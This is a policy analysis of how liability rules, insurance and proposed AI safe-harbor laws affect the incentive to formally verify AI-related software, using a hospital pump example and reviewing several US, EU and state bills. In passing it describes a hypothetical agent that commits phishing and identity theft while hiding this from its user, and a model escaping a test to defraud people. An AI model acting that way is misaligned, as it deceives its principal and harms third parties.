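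If the harm were $40 million, the proof would cost $500,000 and prevent only $480,000 of harm, so a reward large enough to persuade the hospital would waste money.

In this example, the waiver changes the hospital's decision only when s is between 0.50 and 0.83. The waiver can never be worth more than the hospital's whole liability, which is s × p × H. If the hospital pays for less than half of the harm, its liability is less than $500,000, so even total immunity is too small a reward to change its decision. If it pays for more than 83%, it verifies even without the waiver. Immunity is therefore a poor substitute for liability where liability is weak.

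As proofs get cheaper, a waiver is more likely to reward verification that would have happened anyway. If a proof cost $200,000, the hospital would verify without a waiver, and patients would bear $240,000 of expected harm a year. With the waiver, they would bear $400,000 and the public would get nothing extra in return. AI has been cutting the cost of proofs quickly, so a waiver that made sense when a legislature passed it could become a pure transfer within a few years.

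### The scope problem

A safe harbor removes hardly any of the hospital's liability if it covers only harms that the proof rules out, such as a flow above the proved limit. Those harms never happen as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The protection against paying damages still has some value because the proof's assumptions can fail, for example if a technician installs an update that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose such failures cause $30,000 of expected harm a year, which the f of 0.6 already takes into account. The hospital's share is $12,000, so the protection saves it only that amount.

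The shield could also save legal costs. A patient who receives an overdose doesn't know why it happened and may sue on the theory that the software exceeded its limit. With a safe harbor, the court might dismiss that claim early. If early dismissals saved $50,000 a year, the shield would be worth $62,000 in all, less than a quarter of the $260,000 the hospital needs.

Legal costs might well be higher than that. Shavell cites estimates, now decades old, that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. Suppose the hospital's own share is 50 cents per dollar, or $200,000 a year. The proof alone would save $120,000 of that, because fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits, leaving at most $80,000 for any shield to save. The hospital's total saving would be at most $452,000, still less than the cost. The saving in legal costs can't be added to the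 saving from the insurer's loading, which already includes the cost of defending claims.

The sum leaves out the value of certainty. Doctors typically carry almost complete malpractice coverage, even though in theory a doctor who takes reasonable care is never liable for negligence and needs no insurance. *Liability and Liability Insurance* attributes this to courts' mistakes in deciding what counts as negligent, which make careful doctors want protection against both damages and legal bills. An AI deployer facing unsettled law might similarly pay something for a clear rule.

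To make the reward bigger, a legislature would have to cover harms that the proof does not rule out. Let g be the fraction of the remaining liability that it waives. The hospital's total saving becomes

s × f × p × H + g × s × (1 − f) × p × H.

The second term, the reward, contains 1 − f, so the waiver is worth more when the proof prevents less harm. When g is 1, f cancels out and the hospital saves s × p × H whatever it has proved. A proof that prevented 5% of the harm would save the hospital the same $400,000 as one that prevented 95%. If a useless proof cost $50,000, the hospital would gain $350,000 by buying it and society would lose $50,000.

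An insurance discount doesn't have this flaw as long as the insurer estimates f reasonably well, because the discount shrinks when the proof does less. This supports the warning in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) against replacing liability insurance with a cruder substitute such as "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard". The warning concerns certificates, but it applies at least as strongly to proofs, because a valid proof can establish almost nothing.

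A broad waiver can leave victims better off as a group. Without the proof, they bear $600,000 of expected harm a year that the hospital doesn't pay for. With the proof and total immunity, they bear all of the remaining harm, but that is only $400,000. They gain whenever f is greater than s, provided the hospital would not have verified anyway. This is the strongest argument for a broad safe harbor, but a patient injured by something outside the specification can recover nothing.

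It also assumes that the hospital stays equally careful about everything else, which is doubtful. At s = 0.4, the hospital has reason to spend up to 40 cents to prevent a dollar of harm. Under total immunity, its only remaining reasons are concern for its patients and its reputation. It might train nurses less thoroughly, or put off a barcode system that checks the drug's concentration. If the unproved harm rose by a quarter, from $400,000 to $500,000, the increase would cancel the $100,000 social gain from the proof, except for whatever the hospital saved on precautions.

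In Shavell's analysis of negligence, courts can't include a part of a company's care in the standard if they can't observe it, so the company has too little reason to provide it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell didn't extend the argument to proofs, but it follows fairly directly that a safe harbor that required only a proof would in effect make the proof the whole standard of care, leaving the company little legal reason to do anything else.

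*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites some evidence on the other side, from a study of the US Military Health System by Frakes and Gruber (2019). Active-duty patients treated at military facilities cannot sue for negligent care, but military dependents and patients treated at civilian facilities can. Immunity cut diagnostic testing by roughly 22%, but the researchers found that deaths, unplanned readmissions and patient-safety measures did not measurably worsen. Some of the care that liability induces may therefore be useless, and a shield that removed it would save money.

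This is decent evidence against assuming that every shield causes harm, but weaker evidence about AI companies. Doctors see their patients and answer to their profession, which gives them reasons to be careful that a software company dealing with strangers may lack. The study also confirms that immunity changes behavior. Whether the change is harmless depends on which precautions people drop, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

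*Scrutiny and Conservatism* suggests protecting doctors who follow a guideline, with an exception for documented, clinically justified departures. The same concern applies to proofs, because a hospital that wants liability protection might keep a crude flow limit it can prove instead of adopting a better rule it can't.

*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes the same tension in data law, where a safe harbor can protect organizations that share data. Organizations won't share if the safe harbor is too narrow or burdensome, but if it is too broad, they have less incentive to prevent harm and the risk moves to third parties. The problem is worse for proofs, because a narrow safe harbor is worth less as the proof gets better.

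### Spreading the cost over many customers

The hospital pays the full cost of its proof, but a software producer can divide the cost among its customers. Gligor, Perrig and Basin, in *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, argue that this makes proofs easy to afford without any legal reward. They propose that the producer isolate a few small, critical components and prove only those secure.

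In one example, a typical US company suffers three breaches a year, each costing at least $2.9 million, for an annual total of at least $8.7 million. Verifying three components of 72,500 lines each, at $40 a line, also costs $8.7 million, but the producer pays only once.

Let t be the number of weaknesses an attacker could exploit in the product and b the number that the proofs remove. Let m be the number of customers and n the number of years they use the software. Gligor and colleagues assume that the proofs reduce losses from breaches by a fraction ε = b/(t − b). Customers together save ε × $8.7 million × m × n, and the producer can recoup its $8.7 million if they save more than that. This requires ε > 1/(mn), which rearranges to

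t < b(mn + 1).

Based on a survey of unpatched vulnerabilities, t is estimated to be at most 1,994. If b = 3, 332 customers over two years are enough to meet the condition.

The proofs remove only 3 of 1,994 weaknesses, which cuts each customer's losses by about 0.15%. But 332 companies that each lose $8.7 million a year for two years lose about $5.8 billion in total, so a 0.15% cut saves them about $8.7 million together. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of those losses, which Gligor and colleagues calculate by setting the probability of a breach to 1.

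Gligor and colleagues' own insurance figures cast doubt on this. They calculate that a company could insure against three such breaches for about $21,750 a year. No insurer would charge so little if it expected to pay $8.7 million. If expected losses were as low as the premium, the producer would need 400 times as many customer-years, or roughly 26,500 customers over ten years. They put typical markets at tens of thousands of customers and about ten years, so proofs might still pay for very popular software, but not in the very small markets they have in mind. Expected losses are probably somewhere between the two figures, because cyber policies exclude some kinds of breach.

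The formula for ε is also questionable because it treats every weakness as equally likely to be attacked and assumes that blocking three of them prevents a proportionate share of breaches. An attacker who finds those three blocked can try the other 1,991. If attackers always do this, the proofs prevent no breaches. If attackers strongly prefer the verified components, a case Gligor and colleagues also consider, the proofs prevent far more than 0.15% of breaches. The choice of which components to verify therefore matters much more than the number verified.

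Even if the market as a whole gains, the producer still has to recover the cost from its customers. With 332 customers, the price would rise by about $26,000 each. No customer could tell from experience whether its losses had fallen by 0.15%, and a rival without proofs could charge less. The argument also covers only customers' own losses, not those of patients or bystanders.

Gligor and colleagues add that companies need proofs because insurers can't cover every company. They divide the $3.2 billion in US cyber premiums for 2021 by $2.9 million per breach and conclude that 5,932 of 6,300 listed companies could not have had coverage. This calculation assumes every policyholder will have three breaches a year, which ignores how insurance pools risk. Premiums of $3.2 billion would pay for about 147,000 policies at $21,750 each. Their stronger argument is that insurers exclude some losses, such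 as those from breaches through known but unpatched flaws. A company has to bear those losses alone, which gives it some extra reason to prevent them.

### When one company's proof helps others

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about what markets will supply in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They mostly use "verification" to mean people checking the work of AI agents, so applying their result to machine-checked proofs extends it.

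In their model, each of many deployers chooses an amount of verification effort v. Its cost, κ(v), rises at an increasing rate. Effort by any deployer produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use, so the total effort V raises s_v, the share of AI output that people can afford to check. But each deployer bears only a fraction ϑ of the social cost of bad output that nobody caught. It stops adding effort when

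κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L × ∂s_v/∂V.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the benefit the deployer takes into account. L is the amount of AI labor in use, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI does what people intend. A planner acting for society would set ϑ to 1, so companies verify too little whenever ϑ is below 1, and they stop verifying as ϑ approaches zero.

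The fraction ϑ plays the same role as s in the hospital's decision, but here effort can vary smoothly, so even a small increase in liability produces some extra verification. Real companies fall between the two models. The hospital can't buy half a proof, but it can choose how many properties to prove, and a reward too small to justify one proof may justify a cheaper one.

Catalini and colleagues use ϑ to cover two different problems. One is that a company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, which stricter liability can fix. The other is that its tools and knowledge help its competitors. Even a company that paid in full for its own accidents would ignore the accidents its work could prevent elsewhere. Setting s to 1 is therefore enough for the hospital's private proof, but not for a proof the whole industry could reuse. They leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper.

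They also calculate a company's best budget for verification, which rises with the amount of AI it deploys and with what it pays for harm from unverified output, and falls as the AI becomes better aligned. They don't discuss safe harbors for proofs, but a broad one would reduce what companies pay for harm from anything outside the specification, so companies would spend less on checking what the specification leaves out.

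Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a less uniform shortage of safety investment. His model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and captures only part of the benefit it creates. But Tsoy's main measures count accidents only where they cost the firms money, so firms that invest too much for the industry's profit may still invest too little for the victims. He also leaves out catastrophic risks.

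The provider's problem applies directly to proofs. Suppose three hospitals use the same pump software, and a single proof costing $500,000 would cover all of them. Each hospital would save $240,000, so none would buy the proof alone, but together they would save $720,000. The developer could verify the software once and raise its fees. If bargaining gave it half of the savings, it would collect only $360,000, so it wouldn't buy the proof either. In this case, a reward that goes only to deployers leads to verification only if the developer can capture enough of it through its prices.

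Tsoy considers fines for accidents and subsidies for safety investment. Fines raise s, and subsidies lower the C that a company pays. Both increase investment in his model, but fines cut profits and may slow AI adoption, while subsidies require public money. For the single hospital, a subsidy of a little over $260,000 a year would be enough, and patients would keep their claims for the harm that the proof doesn't prevent.

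## What AI companies are liable for, and the bills that would limit it

The hospital's 40% share of the harm was an assumption, and nobody can yet measure the actual share. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who has to pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful companies have to be. The developer and the deployer both influence what a model does, so each can blame the other. Until courts settle more of these questions, a company can only guess how much protection from lawsuits is worth.

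### The narrow question in a negligence case

A patient who sues for negligence has to identify something the hospital or the developer should have done differently, which lawyers call the breach. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that US courts consider a narrow range of conduct when looking for a breach. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car.

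Weil expects the same in AI cases. Courts would ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built a system with those capabilities when researchers knew so little about controlling it.

Weil doesn't discuss formal verification, but by the same argument a hospital probably risks little in court by not asking for a proof, as long as few other hospitals ask for one.

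Following common practice is not a complete defense, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry radios, but radios were cheap and would have let the crews take shelter. A patient could make the same argument about proofs once they are cheap enough. The argument would be easiest for crashes, now that AI can rule them out quickly for many libraries, and much harder for dosing rules, which people still have to review. If a court accepted it, companies that skipped verification would face more liability without new legislation.

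Sometimes a victim can't prove that anyone was careless. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

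Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, no matter how careful it had been. A proof would not be a defense, but it could still save the developer money if it helped prevent the theft, for example by verifying a gate that stopped the agent from emailing strangers.

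### Product liability

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. They have often treated it as a service or as information, which leaves an injured person to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

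In many states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A verified component could be that alternative. If one vendor sells a pump controller with a proved dose limit at a similar price, a patient injured by a rival's unverified controller could cite it as the safer design. No court appears to have relied on such a comparison yet, but the argument follows from the existing test.

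The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, among others, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A vendor that advertised its whole system as "verified" when the proofs covered only a few parts could face the warranty claim.

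The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability on manufacturers and counts software, including AI, as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the start date given by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. They can also presume one if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

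A manufacturer has several defenses. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, though this doesn't work if the defect came from software or updates still under its control. It can show that the law required the feature that made the product defective. It can also show that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this last defense in some circumstances.

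European law gives companies no specific defense for having a proof. A proof could still help a manufacturer rebut a presumption of defect, at least where the alleged defect would violate the proved property. But easy verification also weakens the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, which depends on what science could have found, not on what the company knew. If an AI model could have found the bug in an afternoon by trying to prove that the program never crashes, the company will have trouble arguing that nobody could have found it. The law may therefore put more pressure on companies to attempt proofs than its text suggests, though no court has yet applied the new rules.

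The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Product liability mostly concerns manufacturers, so a European patient with a complaint about how a hospital used AI software still depends mainly on national law.

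### What contracts already limit

Vendors of AI models, like other software vendors, commonly cap what they owe a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for the model behind its pumps, and a flaw in the model leads to a $50 million judgment against the hospital. Even if the vendor was at fault, the cap limits the hospital's recovery to $200,000, or 0.4% of the loss.

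The company in the best position to verify the model therefore owes its customers very little if the model fails. Most of the developer's uncapped potential liability is to people who never signed the contract, such as the patient, because the contract's cap doesn't bind them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would let companies divide liability by contract largely as they choose, except for harm to these third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

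Contracts could also reward proofs without legislation. A vendor could offer to lift the cap on its liability for any violation of a proved property. This would cost the vendor little if the proof and its assumptions were sound, and the hospital could infer from the offer how much the vendor trusted them.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has proposed shielding AI developers from some claims if they meet a private body's safety standards (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). He begins his case by comparing AI with other basic technologies. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a customer misused electricity. Ball thinks making an AI developer pay for everything people do with its models would be just as unreasonable.

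Ball also doubts that lawsuits would produce good safety standards. He expects that judges and juries without expertise would write the first rules, in whichever cases came up, and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. He adds that in the 1980s, after American courts had extended strict liability to products, makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggled to afford or even obtain insurance.

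The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a power company can do almost nothing about how customers use its current, while an AI developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and make its safeguards harder to evade. Ball lists these among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. Liability for misuse would give developers a reason to do these tasks well.

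Under Ball's plan, a legislature would authorize a government commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that opted in would choose one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify that it met the standards. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims (claims for damages over wrongful harm, including negligence and product liability) arising from other people's misuse of its models.

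For example, if a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Consumer protection, civil rights and other statutes would apply as before.

The protection would not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards. The commission could also revoke a body's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

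Ball includes this collective penalty to keep developers from all choosing the most lenient body. Suppose five developers share a lenient body, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that makes the body lose its license. Each developer then has nearly a 10% chance a year of losing its protection. If a stricter body cut each developer's risk of causing such a disaster to 0.5%, the chance of losing protection would be about 2.5%.

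That gives developers some reason to prefer strict bodies, but only if they believe the commission would act. If most of the industry used the same body, revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbor. Full protection could stop at a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection. Another version would replace the safe harbor with a presumption covering all tort claims, though he expects some companies would then decline to join.

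A formal proof could help a developer qualify for protection under this plan, because Ball puts few limits on the standards a private body may set. Such a body could require proofs or accept them in place of some tests. But the best candidates for proof are often permission rules, and the deployer often builds the gate that enforces them. The protection goes to the developer, so the hospital in the earlier example would get none for its proof.

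### How California's safe harbor disappeared

State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 proposed a similar exchange in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that had been certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. This protection was broader than Ball's because it was not limited to misuse by customers.

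By May 2025, the bill had narrowed its protection for certified developers to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Senate held the bill in committee later that month and revived it in January 2026. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, would have had a commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

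The final version of SB 813 passed the Assembly 67 to 6 on August 30, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 9. CIO Dive reports that he signed it along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The law contains no safe harbor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations. These are auditors the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. They may charge a market rate to the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

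This adds little to existing law. As Weil and Arnold point out, a company accused of negligence can already argue that following good practices shows reasonable care. The provision also isn't limited to favorable audits, so a patient could presumably use a bad one against the company.

Having a designated organization check a proof would add equally little to the proof's value as evidence. An organization applying for designation has to describe the technologies and methods it plans to use, so it could propose to check formal proofs. Its audit would then count as relevant evidence if it followed an identified standard. But the hospital could already offer the proof itself as evidence, with an expert to explain it.

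### The RISE Act

The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would limit AI developers' liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. Before deployment, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification. The model card describes the training data, evaluations, intended uses and limitations, and the specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

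In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that this is blanket immunity and emphasizes that professionals would keep their duty to check the system's output (Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). If a doctor relied on a faulty AI recommendation, the patient could still sue the doctor. The bill would move liability from the developer to the professional, who usually has much less ability to fix the software.

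Under the RISE Act, a developer would get the same immunity whether or not it had proved anything. The bill's "model specification" is not a formal specification that a proof checker can use. A developer could mention a proof in its model card, but the bill doesn't require one.

The bill could discourage some developers from attempting verification. A developer that discovers a new and material failure has 30 days to update its documents and can lose its immunity for harm that a late update causes. A developer that never attempts a proof may find fewer failures and so have less to disclose, though ignoring obvious warning signs might count as recklessness.

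PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

### Illinois

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would offer a much larger liability shield for a similar amount of disclosure. It covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

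A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report. The protocol would need only a high-level summary of matters such as testing, cybersecurity and risk thresholds, which the developer would choose itself. A developer with poor test results could therefore qualify if it followed its protocol, summarized the results and was not reckless in releasing the model. It would not have to publish anything new for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

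The shield also has an odd threshold, since a developer could be liable for a disaster that injures 99 people but immune if it injures 100. Ball's optional threshold instead gives less protection for larger harms. A company that couldn't pay the damages from the largest disasters already has too little reason to prevent them, and immunity would remove even that, although there is an argument for shielding companies from losses that would bankrupt them.

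As with the RISE Act, a developer would get the same immunity whether or not it had proved an important safety property. Without a published protocol, it would generally get no immunity, even if it had a proof.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), but the bill stalled. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

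Illinois then enacted a different law, SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Similar laws in California and New York do not require these audits. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

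Those penalties also apply to a developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. A developer that promised in its framework to verify certain software would therefore risk a fine if it failed to do so. This gives developers a reason to keep such promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them, since they wouldn't risk a fine for skipping verification they never promised.

### The debate in late 2026

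The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump said the Justice Department should also intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned companies to report incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm".

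Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that experts doubt whether existing law covers AI agents that act on their own. Courts often can't identify who is liable at present, which weakens the case for relying on liability.

The administration's statements suggest it is unlikely to grant immunity in exchange for safety measures. Constantin reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he wants product liability to discipline the industry. But *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software company Emergent, says the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the change would limit penalties from government agencies but would not stop injured people from suing. It would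 also reward companies for reporting failures, not for proving that some failures can't happen.

Several proposals in Congress would expand liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, October 7. A week earlier, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covered a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

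These proposals would raise s, the share of harm that companies pay for, and so make any useful proof more valuable. Making it easier for third parties to bring claims could matter a lot to a developer whose contract caps what it owes customers.

Another approach is to write a duty of care into federal law. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a discussion draft that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports on a narrower plan that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The plan would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe,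 and the company could challenge the decision in court.

The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A proof might help a company show it had met such a duty, as it can in an ordinary negligence case. The plan would also override state AI laws, so its wording could determine whether state experiments with independent verification survive.

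Trahan has also worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Obernolte says the act would require the largest developers to be transparent, undergo independent evaluation and report serious incidents. An evaluator could presumably examine proofs, but these requirements are duties for the developer, and a proof would not shield it from lawsuits.

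Anthropic has favored liability for actual catastrophes over detailed rules. In 2024 it asked California lawmakers to rewrite SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, to take that approach. Under its proposal, a company would be liable for a catastrophe it caused, and the quality of its safety plan would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. A strong proof would therefore help the company's defense, but a court would decide how much. Anthropic's more recent draft bill deals separately with government powers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that it would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk.

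### Does certification replace safety with paperwork?

Weil and Arnold object to giving companies immunity for light measures such as disclosure and third-party checks. As with a broad waiver for proofs, a company that met the listed requirements would have much less reason to take other precautions. Nobody yet knows which precautions work best for AI, so the list will probably be wrong. Weil and Arnold add that such safe harbors would be historically unusual, although the federal SAFETY Act and some state cybersecurity laws already link legal protection to approved products or security programs.

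They also argue that insurance can't fill the gap, because if a safe harbor removes part of the liability, premiums stop reflecting the full risk. So the two rewards for verification can work against each other. For example, a hospital with complete immunity would have no liability premium to discount.

Supporters of certification can reasonably reply that tort litigation also performs badly. Ball notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they teach other companies little. An annual audit can find a problem before anyone gets hurt. Ball would also keep certified companies liable for gross negligence.

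Ball suggests that letting companies choose between certification and ordinary liability would provide a market test of the two systems. The test would show which system companies prefer but not which is safer, since a company would choose weak standards if they came with immunity, and the people it harmed would have no say in the choice.

The objection is strongest against SB 3444, which would have given developers immunity for catastrophes in return for little more than published summaries. It is weaker against Ball's plan, where an outside body checks the developer and can withdraw the developer's protection. Even Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified where injuries are common despite proper care, as in healthcare. A hospital might have a better claim to some protection than the developer of a general-purpose model.

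A compensation fund could partly address the problem by paying victims whom a safe harbor prevents from suing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes quick relief for victims from deterrence and market incentives, and favors combining the three. Ball cites an estimate that the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary lawsuits. But Ball's plan, the RISE Act and SB 3444 all lack such a fund.

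The Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, urges lawmakers to be careful about who certifies that a company is making a good-faith effort. Formal proofs make that choice less important, because checking them requires no trust in an auditor. But someone still has to decide which theorem deserves a reward, and a company choosing for itself could pick one with little connection to the harm people fear.

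## How a safe harbor tied to a proof would work

None of the recent AI bills would protect a company specifically because it had a machine-checked proof. The closest proposal is a master's thesis about household devices. *A formal methods safe harbor* (Wood, 2019) argues that manufacturers of internet-connected products should be immune from one type of government lawsuit if they use proofs to make those products more secure. Extending this scheme to AI is fairly natural because most of what companies can now prove about AI products concerns the ordinary software around the model.

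### Wood's verified light switch

These lawsuits come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against "unfair" practices, which are those that cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. It has used this power against companies with poor data security. In 2013, for example, it settled with TRENDnet, which made home security cameras, after hackers posted links to live feeds from nearly 700 of the cameras. TRENDnet had to run a security program and accept outside assessments for 20 years.

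Wood's technical contribution was a connected lightbulb switch with a proof that certain types of software attack can't work on it. A project description from PLDI, a programming-languages conference, describes how a research team built what appears to be the same device, a lightbulb controller that accepts commands over an Ethernet card. The team first made a working version from conventional parts, with C code running on a commercial RISC-V microcontroller. It then replaced the hardware and software separately with versions written inside the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), and showed that each replacement worked with the remaining conventional parts.

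*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021), which Wood co-wrote, presented the finished result two years after the thesis. It describes one machine-checked proof that covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. Bugs often arise where two layers meet, because the people who built them had slightly different ideas of how they would fit together. A proof across all the layers rules those bugs out. It also leaves fewer assumptions to dispute when deciding whether a safe harbor applies. An investigator wouldn't have to ask whether the compiler had introduced an error, though the factory might still have built the chip incorrectly.

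Wood suggested describing what a proof covers with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software flaw types maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. A manufacturer would tell the FTC which numbered types it defends against. For example, CWE-787 is writing data outside the memory set aside for it, and CWE-306 is failing to check a user's identity before performing a critical function. Strangers could watch a TRENDnet camera without a password, so a proof against CWE-787 would not have helped the company's customers. Listing the covered types would make that gap easier to see than labeling the box "verified."

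The entries are in English, so somebody has to turn each one into a formal specification. For CWE-787, the specification is nearly the same for every program. For CWE-306, it depends on which functions are critical and who may use them, so a specification for a camera would not work for a pump. Steve Lipner, in Lawfare in 2024, counted nine design-level flaws among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Such flaws almost always arise because developers failed to put controls on particular data or operations. A safe harbor that began with the types of weakness that are easiest to formalize would miss many of these flaws.

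Wood wanted the safe harbor to change over time so that manufacturers would keep strengthening their software. A regulator might start by requiring proofs that software has no memory errors, then a few years later also require proofs that it has no missing password checks. For AI, revising the requirements often enough would also keep the safe harbor from mostly rewarding routine work as proofs get cheaper.

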